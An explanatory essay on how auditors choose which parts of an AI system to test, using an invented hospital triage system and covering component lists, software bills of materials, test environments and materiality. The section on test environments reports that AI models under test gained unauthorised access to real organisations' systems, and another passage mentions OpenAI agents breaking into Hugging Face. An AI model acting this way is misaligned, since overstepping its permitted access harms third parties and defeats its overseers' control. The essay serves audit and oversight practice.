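# Choosing which components of an AI system to test independently when audit resources are limited

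## What an AI audit tests and why it must choose

An AI audit examines an AI system against stated criteria and reports the results to the system's owner, a regulator or the public. The system usually combines a model with data, software, filters, screens and services from several suppliers, and an outside auditor can rarely test all of it. Auditors therefore draw up a scope, which lists the parts they will test, how deeply they will test each, and what they will leave out. If the scope leaves out a dangerous part, the danger remains, and an accurate report on the other parts can mislead readers into thinking the whole system is safe.

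### What surrounds the model

A model is a large set of numbers that a training program has adjusted, using example data, until the outputs are useful. It can affect people only after someone writes the software that sends it inputs, decides what to do with its outputs, and shows the result to a person or passes it to another machine. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) adopts the OECD's definition of an AI system, which is broad enough to include all of this. It covers any machine-based system that works out from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions that can affect the physical or virtual world.

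In November 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced what outside assessors might see. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the list included model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), source code, training and evaluation data, monitoring systems and technical documentation. *Independent Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, a US government agency for telecommunications policy, recommends that evaluations also cover the origin and quality of the data and the controls inside the company that builds or runs the system.

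To plan the tests, an auditor divides the system into components, which are the parts that make sense to test as units, such as a model, a dataset, a filter, a connecting program or a test tool. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that each step from a model to a system to several interacting systems adds sources of variation to the result. She thinks researchers have yet to work out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI well.

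### Evaluation, audit and assurance

In *Assessing AI*, a survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, Bogen (2025) found that people in the field sometimes use these words as synonyms and sometimes use them for quite different exercises. As a result, a regulator, a company and a campaigner can all ask for an "audit" and expect different things.

An evaluation measures what a system or component does. Testers give it questions or scenarios and analyse the responses to learn what it can do or whether it misbehaves. Anyone can run an evaluation, including the developer. An audit compares such measurements, often along with documents and interviews, against criteria and delivers findings to somebody who can act on them. For example, an evaluation might find that a program that summarises medical notes drops one symptom in every two hundred. Whether a hospital should accept that error rate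 is a question for an audit, and answering it requires first deciding how serious a failure has to be to be unacceptable.

Assurance means giving people justified confidence in a system throughout its life, and audits are one part of it. Kim and colleagues borrow the distinction from business accounting, where they say an audit checks a company's statements and records while assurance also examines the processes that produced them. They add that audits mostly come after deployment and look for fault, whereas assurance runs throughout development and aims at improvement. These last two contrasts hold less firmly. For instance, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a plan for outside evaluators to examine OpenAI's models during training, and NTIA's list for an audit includes internal controls, which Kim and colleagues would count as assurance.

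The difference between checking a result and checking the process behind it still matters for anyone who wants to save money on tests. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their framework does not establish that a good process causes good outcomes; they rely on the common premise that it helps. A well-kept development log is some evidence about a component, but it cannot replace a test of that component.

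Independent testing is testing by people who did not build the component and do not answer to those who did. Developers have the advantage of access to the system and knowledge of it, and NTIA judged in 2024 that internal evaluation methods were more mature. But a company may be lenient when it evaluates its own work, and NTIA concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough. Developers accept at least the weaker claim that outside testing is useful. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards.

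Independence also comes in degrees. The most independent assessors on Bogen's scale face no constraint on what they may ask or how they may describe the answer, and few arrangements in 2026 come near that. METR, a US nonprofit that tests what advanced AI systems can do without human help, evaluated OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR (2026) disclosed at the start of its account that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, describes mixed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. It takes no payment from OpenAI and keeps editorial control of its report, but OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for further access and may ask for redactions. Transluce also may not publish anything about models that OpenAI keeps for internal use.

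Giving auditors more access can make them less independent. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, innovation and society, told Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that seating auditors among a company's staff is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture." But auditors cannot test a component they cannot see, so some of that risk may be unavoidable.

### Why auditors cannot test everything

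Outside evaluation is a tiny field compared with the AI industry. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that it consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR, among the most prominent, had around 35 employees when Business Insider reported on it, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Anthropic, which develops the Claude models and is one of the companies METR assesses, had 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from about 940 at the end of 2024. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* reports those figures from the company's stock-market filing. Anthropic therefore had roughly 150 employees for each one at METR, and the risk assessment described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026) also covered Google, Meta and OpenAI.

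The funding gap is even wider. METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it free access to their models, and it recently secured commitments of around $71 million over six months. Anthropic took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. At that rate, $71 million is about fourteen hours of revenue. The comparison mainly shows scale, since revenue is not a testing budget. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, however, says the shortage is of talent, and the organisation has struggled to hire enough researchers while advertising salaries of up to $503,000.

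Auditors also have little time. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that evaluates what models can do in biology, five business days to assess its model Astra before release. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then received only four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty. Testers also told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that they often share a single connection to a model, with a cap on its use, and run out of queries before they finish testing. Few laws yet require developers to admit auditors, so evaluators have little power to negotiate better terms.

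Testing even one component thoroughly can be expensive. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test that would require models to find serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he would have to buy knowledge of such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Auditors also can't make up the difference by asking for more documents. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around thirty AI companies, told Krywko that access to a million documents is no more useful than access to none, because auditors get nothing done either way. He thinks an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, and that a role without one goes unaudited. By that rule, the audit team for a hospital system built by clinicians, statisticians, interface designers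 and network engineers would need all four. The rule is strict, and a good generalist could presumably find some faults in a specialist's work, but it explains why a small team will miss some faults even with more time.

Investigators have tried using AI to do the reading. During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts models and datasets. Three outside researchers later investigated, spending a total of six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave a large part of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment and reliability they rated significantly below those of human researchers. Better agents will help, but they will also add components whose reliability someone has to check.

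More staff would help, but auditors would still have to choose what to test. A system of seven components has 21 pairs that might interact badly and 127 possible combinations of one or more components, before anyone varies the inputs. Suppliers also update their products, which can make a finished test out of date. It is also hard to make test results informative outside the settings in which testers obtained them, as Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR.

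So every audit has a scope, whether or not anyone has reasoned about it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes recent agreements that set such scopes. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months studying whether models covertly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's own alignment tests, which check whether models behave as their developers intend, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training.

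Critics mostly object to what these assignments leave out. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that METR had proposed a broader survey. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale objects that only two of the four assessors seem free to talk to employees, who are best placed to point out what an assessment has missed. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, adds that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices.

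OpenAI replies that no standard for such assessments exists yet and that it expects to deepen them. The largest training run may well be the right place to begin, but these scopes came out of negotiations over access. Outsiders who read the eventual reports will need another reason to believe that the assessors could safely skip the rest.

### The question, and an invented hospital

An auditor with a limited budget must decide which components deserve independent testing and avoid omitting any whose failure would be dangerous. These are separate tasks, because a ranking by importance can get its first three entries right and still put a component whose failure could be lethal in sixth place, too low for the budget to cover.

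An invented example shows how easily that happens. Imagine a hospital that uses an AI system for triage, the sorting of arriving patients by how soon they need a doctor. The hospital and its system are fictional. The system has seven components:

1. a language model, bought from an outside supplier, that summarises each patient's notes;
2. a risk model that scores the patient's urgency from the summary;
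3. the past patient records on which the developers trained the risk model;
4. an emergency rule that reads the same summary and sends about 1% of patients straight to a doctor;
5. the connecting software that carries information from one component to the next;
6. the screen on which a nurse sees the results;
7. the test set and test tools with which the developers check the system.

A patient arrives with chest pain, and a clerk types up the notes. The language model summarizes them. The emergency rule checks the summary for signs that the patient cannot wait, and the risk model scores the same summary. The connecting software sends the result to the nurse's screen, and the nurse acts on it. The past records and test tools are not used in this sequence, but the records shaped the risk model's scores, and the tools gave the developers their reasons for trusting the system.

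The auditor of this invented hospital has enough money to test three components properly, and the harm of concern is an emergency patient left waiting. The risk model is an obvious pick because it does the scoring, and the training records seem a natural companion to it. The emergency rule applies to only 1 patient in 100, but an hour's delay may be fatal for that patient. The test tools are never used on patients. If the test set contains hardly any emergencies, however, good results from it are weak evidence about whether emergency patients will be left waiting, and an auditor who borrows the developers' tools will repeat their mistake.

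Financial auditors and safety engineers have long faced the same kind of shortage. Auditors cannot check every transaction in a company's books, so they decide what size or kind of misstatement would change the decisions of people who rely on the accounts, a threshold they call materiality, and concentrate their tests where such a misstatement could occur. Safety engineers rank the parts of an aircraft or a reactor by criticality, meaning how bad the outcome would be if the part failed, however unlikely the failure. In the invented hospital, a financial auditor would start with the language model, because every patient's notes pass through it, and a safety engineer would start with the emergency rule.

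## What counts as a component and where the system ends

The seven components of the invented hospital system are one way to divide it, and an auditor could choose another. Financial auditors make the same kind of choice when they audit a group of companies. *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (2022), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), defines a component as "an entity, business unit, function or business activity, or some combination thereof" (paragraph 14(b)). The group auditor, who is responsible for the opinion on the whole group, determines the components in order to plan and perform the audit, so they need not match the company's own divisions.

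For example, an auditor may treat three legally separate companies as one component if they do similar business in the same place, under the same managers and controls. An auditor may also treat a shared service centre, such as an office that pays the bills for every company in the group, as its own component.

An auditor who merges units still has to consider each of them. The IAASB holds the group auditor responsible for assessing the risks in every unit whose figures go into the accounts, including units that nobody will test. Splitting also has a drawback, because aggregation risk, the chance that undetected errors add up to a serious one, generally grows with the number of components that auditors test separately.

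### Two ways to divide the hospital system

An auditor of the invented hospital's system might keep the seven parts as the developers built them, or might divide the system into three components according to what happens to a patient. The first would be the ordinary route, in which the patient's notes pass through the language model, the risk model and the connecting software to the nurse's screen. The second would be the emergency route, in which the notes pass through the same language model to the emergency rule, and the connecting software sends the patient straight to a doctor. The third would be the evidence for trusting the system, which consists of the past records and the test tools.

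Suppose a clerk types "crushing chest pain, sweating" and the language model shortens it to "chest discomfort". Auditors who test the seven parts separately could easily miss the danger. The one testing the language model may accept the summary as roughly accurate. The one testing the emergency rule will write sample summaries containing "chest pain", and the rule will work every time. An auditor who tests the whole emergency route would enter the clerk's original words and see that no doctor was called.

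Testing by route can also miss errors that cancel out within a route. The language model might exaggerate symptoms while the risk model scores them low because its developers trained it on exaggerated summaries. The urgency scores would look sensible until the supplier released a version of the language model that exaggerated less, and then they would all be too low. A separate test of the language model would have revealed the exaggeration. Testing rare cases by route is also slow. If the auditor sends 1,000 randomly chosen patients through the invented system, the emergency rule acts for about ten of them, whereas someone testing the rule alone can give it 1,000 emergencies in an afternoon.

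The definition in ISA 600 allows combinations, so an auditor can list all seven parts and still choose to test a whole route. Few people who assess AI do anything similar. For *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents and found 58 on audits that examine how the parts of an AI system fit together. About two-thirds of the 58 propose or outline a method rather than apply an existing one. The review also cites an earlier count in which 57.3% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and only 3% the full system. Its searches ended in November 2024, so newer audits may do better.

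Both ways of dividing the hospital's system also leave out the clerk and the nurse. Davis and colleagues found that auditors draw a system's boundary around some combination of six elements: the input data, the model, the output, the user's interaction with it, the setting in which it runs, and the wider collection of systems and organisations around it. *Artificial Intelligence*, the accounting firm BDO's guidance for auditors who check the computer controls behind financial accounts, draws a narrower boundary. It lists the model, the data pipelines, the software that coordinates them, AI agents and the platforms that bundle these together. It leaves out test tools and people, but covers people through the idea of reliance. In this sense, managers rely on an AI system when they use its output without redoing or independently checking enough of the work. In the invented hospital, a nurse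 who sees only the score relies on the language model completely, while one who rereads the notes relies on it much less. An auditor who treats the screen as only a display would miss this difference.

### Sound tests and wrong conclusions

A sound test of one part of an AI system can lead to a wrong conclusion about the whole, however the auditor divides the system. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error. The paper is about the companies that develop the most capable models. At these companies, much of the risk arises from interactions between systems that outsiders cannot see, and auditors may drift towards whatever is easiest to examine. Some abstraction errors arise because safe parts can be unsafe in combination, or because the configuration changes after the test. Portfolio blindness and boundary mismatch arise earlier, when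 the auditor decides what to examine.

Portfolio blindness means testing the best-known or best-behaved system and missing a riskier one. A large developer has many models, including unfinished versions, research models for internal use, previews for partners, versions adapted for single customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. An audit can correctly establish that the flagship product is well controlled while one of the others is dangerous. Contracts can make the problem worse. For instance, Transluce is not allowed to publish anything about OpenAI's internal models, so its readers will learn nothing about them.

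A small system can also have a portfolio. Suppose the invented hospital switches to a cheaper backup language model when the main service is overloaded, and the backup handles 5% of emergency patients. If the system misses 1% of emergencies with the main model and 10% with the backup, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 10%, or 1.45%. The backup then accounts for about a third of all missed emergencies. An auditor who tests only on quiet mornings would reach just the main model and report a rate of 1%.

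Boundary mismatch is an error about security. A company may protect its public product with logins, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, while the computers that train its models and the stores that hold their weights (the numbers that make up a model) are easier to enter. Someone who copies the weights can run the model without the public product's filters, so even a thorough test of those filters doesn't address that risk. An intruder could also tamper with the model during training. Brundage and colleagues point out that thieves have taken research-related secrets from at least two leading AI companies. In the invented hospital, the nurse's screen might require a card and a password while the emergency rule's list of danger signs sits in a shared folder that any employee can edit, and a security test of the screen would miss that weakness.

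To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company through three lenses. The models and systems lens covers each model and the filters, instructions and access controls around it. The hardware lens covers how much computing equipment the company has, how secure it is and what the company uses it for. A large unannounced training run still uses computers, so this lens can reveal models that are missing from the company's documents. The governance lens covers who makes decisions, who responds to incidents and whether staff cut corners. It also helps auditors judge documents such as safety reports, because they learn who wrote them and what the writers stood to gain.

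Brundage and colleagues conclude that the company as a whole is the most important unit of analysis. One objection is that an evaluator as small as METR, or with as little time as SecureBio had, could not carry out such an audit. The proposal partly supports this objection, because it describes four levels of assurance and auditors can already provide only the lowest, in which they examine one system over a few weeks or months. The third level requires a lead auditor to stay for several years with many subcontractors, and Brundage and colleagues judged in January 2026 that the third and fourth levels were not yet feasible.

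But examining a company takes less work than testing everything in it. Even at the lowest level, the auditor receives an organisation chart, a list of key staff and written statements from the company, and interviews some of the staff about who reports to whom. That is enough to begin a list of the other systems. Group auditors similarly assess risks across every unit but perform tests at only some. The claim is convincing if it means that auditors should consider the whole company when they list components and word their conclusions, but requiring them to test the whole company each time would stop most audits from starting.

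Several auditors can also share the work. Brundage and colleagues accept that each audit may cover one domain, provided that the audits together cover all three lenses and a lead auditor combines the results. OpenAI has divided its assessments among four organisations, but none will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, a check that belongs under governance. According to ITPro, the "primary audience" for Goodfire's part is OpenAI's own researchers, although Goodfire will publish its findings. Someone will need to tell outsiders which parts of the company the four reports together leave uncovered.

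For the invented hospital, "the whole company" is the wrong boundary because it would include the kitchens and exclude the supplier of the language model. A supplier can do harm even when its model has no fault. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, a financial technology firm in Argentina, lost access to Anthropic's Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. A more useful boundary for the hospital would include anything that could leave an emergency patient waiting if it failed, changed or was withdrawn. The auditor may be unable to test some of these components but can at least list them.

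### Building the list and checking that it is complete

The auditor can start from the output that matters and work backwards. In the invented hospital, that output is the urgency score on the nurse's screen. The screen received the score from the connecting software, which received it from the risk model. The risk model calculated it from a summary that the language model produced from the clerk's notes. At each link, the auditor records what data passed, which program passed it, what settings affected it and who can change any of these. A second trace, starting from the call for a doctor in an emergency, adds the emergency rule to the list of components.

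These traces lead the auditor to five of the seven components, but not to the past records or the test tools, because no patient's data pass through either. To find those, the auditor also traces the developers' claims backwards. The developers believe the risk model works because it did well on a test set, so the test set and the program that ran the test go on the list. The developers trained the risk model on past patient records, so the records go on the list too.

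A trace could continue to the language model's training data and the makers of its computer chips. The auditor has to stop somewhere, usually where access runs out, and should record where and why. For the invented hospital, the entry might read "training data of the language model: not available, outputs tested instead".

Suppliers can save the auditor some of this work by providing a software bill of materials (SBOM). The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* defines an SBOM as a nested inventory, which lists a program's parts and the parts inside them. The US agency CISA and its foreign partners published the guidance in July 2026 as *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*, replacing a US list from 2021.

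The software bill of materials (SBOM) for an AI system needs further entries for its models and data. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) issued minimum elements for these in May, after publishing an outline, *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The seven clusters of elements cover the SBOM itself, the system as a whole, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance indicators. Two elements are especially useful for tracing. "System data flow" records how data move between components, including calls to outside services, and the model description records lineage, such as which earlier model the developer adapted. If a model's producer gives no version number, whoever writes the SBOM should mark it as unknown, and an auditor can follow up on each "unknown".

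The G7 list is voluntary and, according to its text, not exhaustive. Adopting it could still help companies meet some of their duties under the EU AI Act, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026).

Datasets are harder to document than programs because suppliers often cannot hand them over. *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) recommends that the document include a reference to the data and a cryptographic binding, which ties it to one exact version, instead of the data themselves. An auditor of the invented hospital could then confirm that the records they are shown are the ones used to train the risk model. The paper also warns that poisoned or unrepresentative data can cause faults that an analysis of software dependencies alone will not detect.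 Confirming that the hospital has the right records would not show whether they include enough emergencies.

These documents can meet the requirements of their format and still tell an auditor little about how a model might fail. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, collected records of 2.9 million public models on Hugging Face and kept the 97,940 with more than 100 downloads. For each, they generated a bill of materials with an open-source tool that pulls information from the model's public page into CycloneDX, a standard file format. Every required field was present, but those fields do little more than identify the model. The fields on limitations, responsible use and other AI-specific matters were often weak or missing. The study measured only whether a field had content, and some of that content may be wrong. A hospital that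 pays for its model can demand a fuller document in the contract, unlike people who download a free one.

Whether the list of components comes from a trace or a supplier, the auditor should check it against records that people keep for other purposes. To find omissions, the auditor has to start from those records and check that each component in them appears on the list. If the auditor instead starts from the list and looks for each component in the hospital, every one may exist even though the list is incomplete.

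Purchasing records list suppliers that nobody mentioned in interviews. Network records list the outside addresses to which the system's computers connect, including those of free services that don't appear in purchasing records. Computing bills show machines that run at odd hours, perhaps because someone retrains the risk model every Sunday. In the invented hospital, a small monthly charge from a second AI company would lead the auditor to the backup language model. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar check for large developers. A company that cannot account for all its computing may not fully understand its own activities, or may be trying to mislead the auditor.

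Each of these records is incomplete. A free program that a member of staff downloaded and runs on one machine appears in neither the invoices nor the network records, so interviews remain necessary. Comparing two records does give a rough estimate of how much both omit. Suppose the invented hospital's purchasing records contain 12 outside services connected with triage, its network records contain 10, and 8 services appear in both, making 14 different services in all. The network records include 8 of the 12 purchased services, or two-thirds. If they include two-thirds of all services, the total is 10 ÷ ⅔, or 15, so one service is missing from both records. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations. It assumes that the two records are independent, which is doubtful here because large suppliers tend to appear in both and obscure ones in neither. The true number of missing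 services is therefore probably higher, and the estimate is mainly a reason to keep looking.

The auditor then needs to add each unmatched item to the list or explain in writing why it cannot affect the patients in question.

### The test environment as a component

It is easy to leave the test environment, the set of computers, programs and simulated targets on which testers run a model, off a list of components. It often belongs to a contractor, customers never use it, and it may not appear in the product's bill of materials. In 2026, four developers disclosed that models under test had broken into real organisations. In each case, a contractor named Irregular had overseen tests in which the isolation failed.

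Anthropic disclosed its cases first, on 30 July. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but Irregular's environment was connected to the internet without either company knowing. On 5 August, Meta said that a misconfiguration by Irregular had given one of Meta's models internet access, and that the model had exploited a weakness in another company's service (Pardesi and Dey, 2026, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*). OpenAI disclosed a similar case with Irregular, separate from the Hugging Face break-in. In September, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reported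 that Google, the last of the four, had confirmed break-ins by its Gemini model at three companies.

Irregular confirmed that all four disclosures belonged to the same issue and that it had informed the developers in late July, as Constantin also reported. Its chief executive, Dan Lahav, later blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. The company's own account, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, traces the issue to a single test scenario. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's report, in which the three incidents occurred in different scenarios, although all involved the same unintended internet access. Outsiders cannot tell whether the list of affected developers is complete. In August, Irregular declined to say whether the flaw had affected any other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking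 incidents, won't say if there were more*).

In a similar case with a different cause, the UK's AI Security Institute reported unauthorised actions by an Anthropic model on the live internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately granted internet access.

Constantin argues that, because the four developers shared a contractor, the events should be read as a problem with managing suppliers rather than as four losses of control that show what models can do. An auditor who had listed only models as components would have investigated all four and might never have reached the misconfigured test environment they shared. Tracing back from the product's outputs would also have missed it, since customer requests don't pass through a test environment. Tracing back from the evidence each developer used to judge its models would have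 found it at once, because that evidence included results from Irregular, the contractor. Irregular's invoices would have confirmed the link.

Listing the environment as a component is only useful if the auditor then tests it separately, because tests of the model can easily miss a fault in the environment. The break-ins at the three organisations occurred in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. An auditor who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. Checking whether the supposedly isolated machines could reach the internet would have taken far less work, and Anthropic lists that check among the measures that could have exposed the problem sooner.

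A careful contract may not help if it covers only the model under test. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* points out that the agreed scope can be correct while the environment is wrong. It suggests that buyers ask whether a contractor that discovers a misconfiguration three months later could tell them if their runs were affected. The contractor would need a record of which version ran, with what settings, and who approved it. Irregular now plans to document the assumptions behind each test with its customers and to check the environment again before each run.

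The invented hospital's seventh component, its test set and test tools, could do harm in the same way. Suppose the developers test the system by sending imaginary patients through a copy that is still connected to the doctors' pagers. Each simulated emergency would then call a doctor away from a real patient. An auditor's own test tools could cause the same false alarms, so those tools belong on the list too.

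## Materiality: how serious a failure has to be

After listing a system's components, an auditor still needs to know how serious a failure must be to count. Financial auditors use materiality to decide this. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which sets UK auditing standards, defines it in *ISA (UK) 320 (Revised June 2016) (Updated September 2025)* (2025), its version of the international standard. A misstatement, meaning an error or omission in a company's accounts, is material if one could reasonably expect it, alone or together with others, to influence the economic decisions people make based on those accounts.

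These people are an idealised group. The auditor may assume that they know something about business, read the accounts with reasonable care, and accept that estimates are uncertain and that audits overlook small errors. The auditor does not consider how an error might affect an individual reader with unusual needs.

### How auditors set the figure

The auditor usually takes a percentage of a benchmark, an amount in the accounts that readers watch closely. The FRC's examples are 5% of profit before tax for a manufacturer and 1% of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit organisation, though it accepts that other percentages may be appropriate. If profits swing from year to year, revenue may be a better benchmark.

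Suppose a manufacturer earns £10 million before tax on revenue of £200 million. Materiality would be £500,000 at 5% of profit, but £2 million at 1% of revenue. The choice of benchmark changes the figure fourfold, and the FRC leaves that choice to professional judgement.

If the auditor chooses £500,000, they then set a lower working figure, called performance materiality, and plan the tests around it. Suppose the manufacturer has overvalued its stock by £400,000 and left out £400,000 of unpaid bills. Tests that aim to find errors of £500,000 could miss both, and the reported profit would be £800,000 too high. With performance materiality at £350,000, the tests should find both. They could still miss three errors of £200,000, so the lower figure reduces aggregation risk without eliminating it. It also makes the audit more expensive, because finer tests need larger samples.

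Auditors set separate, lower materiality figures for items that readers are especially sensitive about, such as directors' pay or a drug company's research spending. They must also revise their figures if they learn something during the audit that would have led them to choose different ones at the start.

### Small errors that matter

By the late 1990s, some US companies and their auditors were treating any error below 5% as immaterial. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, objected in *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999). They accepted a percentage as a first step, but wrote that relying on it exclusively "has no basis in the accounting literature or the law".

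Their reason was that a small error can be material because of its nature, which accountants call qualitative materiality. The error may turn a loss into a profit, hide a failure to meet analysts' forecasts, raise the managers' pay or conceal an illegal transaction. It may also make a company appear to meet the terms of a loan. Suppose the invented manufacturer's bank can demand its money back if profit falls below £9.95 million. If the true profit is £9.94 million, an error that overstates it by £60,000 hides the breach, although the error is only about an eighth of the materiality figure.

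Intent is also evidence that a misstatement is material, because managers who misstate a small amount on purpose presumably believe it would matter to investors. Similarly, if the developers of the invented hospital's triage system deleted three failed cases from their test set, the measured failure rate would hardly change, but the auditor would have reason to doubt everything else they supplied.

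Qualitative arguments can also serve as excuses. The bulletin uses them to show that a small error can be material, but Munter (2022), writing for the SEC's accounting staff, reported that the staff often hear them used to argue that a large error is immaterial. Companies have a motive to do this because correcting old accounts can bring lawsuits and closer scrutiny. An AI developer facing a high failure rate has a similar motive, so an auditor should demand stronger evidence for an argument that excuses a large failure than for one that draws attention to a small one.

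### Whether the idea works for AI

Financial audits have been a model for AI audits before. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) argues that outsiders need similar assurance about AI because AI systems are opaque, change quickly and affect more and more of everyday life. These are good reasons to audit AI, but they don't establish that an auditor could set a materiality figure for it. That would require four further premises:

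1. All failures fit on one scale, as errors in accounts do when auditors express them in pounds.
2. Failures add up.
3. The auditor knows who will read the report and what those readers will decide.
4. Readers can tolerate small failures.

If all four were true, an auditor could choose one figure for the whole system and plan the tests around it. To check them, suppose the invented hospital receives 50,000 patients a year, 500 of them emergencies.

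The triage system can leave an emergency patient waiting, lengthen the wait for everyone else, leak patients' notes, or underrate people who describe their symptoms in a second language. Health economists can measure some of these harms in quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in full health as one and a year in poor health as less. But this unit doesn't cover leaked notes, and any single unit lets a reduction in one harm offset an increase in another. Suppose the auditor counts each missed emergency as equal to 1,000 hours of ordinary waiting. A software update that shortens every patient's wait by six minutes saves 5,000 hours a year. If the update also causes five more missed emergencies a year, the total harm stays the same and the auditor reports no deterioration.

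The SEC's staff reject this kind of cancelling in accounts. If a company materially overstates its revenue, its accounts are misleading even if it overstates its expenses by the same amount and so reports the right profit. For AI, the best solution is to set a separate threshold for each kind of harm, in its own unit. The auditor must then judge, without a formula, whether to spend the next day testing for leaks or for delays. A single scale would still depend on that judgement but would hide it in the exchange rate, here 1,000 hours for one emergency.

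The errors of an AI system's components can't simply be added together the way two overstatements of £400,000 add up to £800,000. The "chest discomfort" summary was only slightly wrong, yet it left an emergency patient without a doctor. The auditor can avoid this problem by counting harmed patients instead of component errors. If bad summaries delay four emergency patients in a month, a network fault delays three, and two patients are affected by both, the total is five.

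The auditor also needs a threshold for differences between groups, because an accurate overall failure rate doesn't show who was harmed. If five of 500 emergencies were missed, the overall rate was 1%. But if all five were among the 50 emergency patients who needed an interpreter, the rate was 10% for them and zero for everyone else.

Financial auditors can focus on investors' needs. The FRC cites an International Accounting Standards Board framework which says that accounts that meet those needs will also meet most of the needs of other readers. The hospital has no such representative reader. Its board decides whether to keep the system, a regulator decides whether to intervene, and a nurse decides how far to trust a score. The patient with chest pain will never read the report and has no decision to make, so a definition of materiality based on readers' decisions protects that patient only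 if someone else's decision happens to do so.

Audits of public bodies offer a partial solution, because the FRC recognises that their main readers are often legislators and regulators, whose decisions may not be economic. An AI auditor could also state whose decision each threshold is meant to inform. A board that has signed a five-year contract might ignore every finding, but some failures could still be material, because the SEC's test is whether a reasonable person would consider them important. For harms that don't bear on any reader's decision, the auditor needs to consult the people who would suffer them.

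An error of £100,000 in the invented manufacturer's profit will probably do investors little harm, and the company can correct it later. One missed emergency is only 0.2% of the invented hospital's yearly total, but it may cause a death. Materiality rules therefore need a zero-tolerance class for harms that are both grave and irreversible. Irreversibility alone is not enough, because a leaked appointment time cannot be made private again but is usually trivial. Safety engineers sort outcomes into severity classes for similar reasons.

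Zero tolerance cannot require the hospital to abandon the system after one failure. If nurses working alone would miss 3% of emergencies and the system misses 1%, abandoning it would add ten missed emergencies a year. An auditor also cannot prove that a system never fails. After 300 simulated emergencies without a miss, the auditor can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 1%, which could still mean almost five missed emergencies a year. The FRC acknowledges a related limit in auditing accounts, where auditors cannot practicably design tests to find every error that would be material solely because of its nature.

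Zero tolerance works better as a rule about how to handle findings. The auditor reports every confirmed case and looks for its cause, however low the overall rate. The hospital then decides whether to suspend the system, repair it or continue using it.

With these repairs, the auditor of the invented hospital might write down the following thresholds, which are also invented:

| Harm | Material if | Working figure for tests | Decision it informs |
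|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients wait too long | More than 4% wait an extra hour | 3% | Board: keep or replace the system |
| One group fares worse than others | The rate of underrated patients differs by over 2 percentage points | 1.5 points | Regulator: intervene or not |
| Minor details leak | More than 10 cases a year | 5 cases | Board: change the supplier's access |
| An emergency patient is left waiting | Any confirmed case | None | Medical director: suspend, repair or continue |

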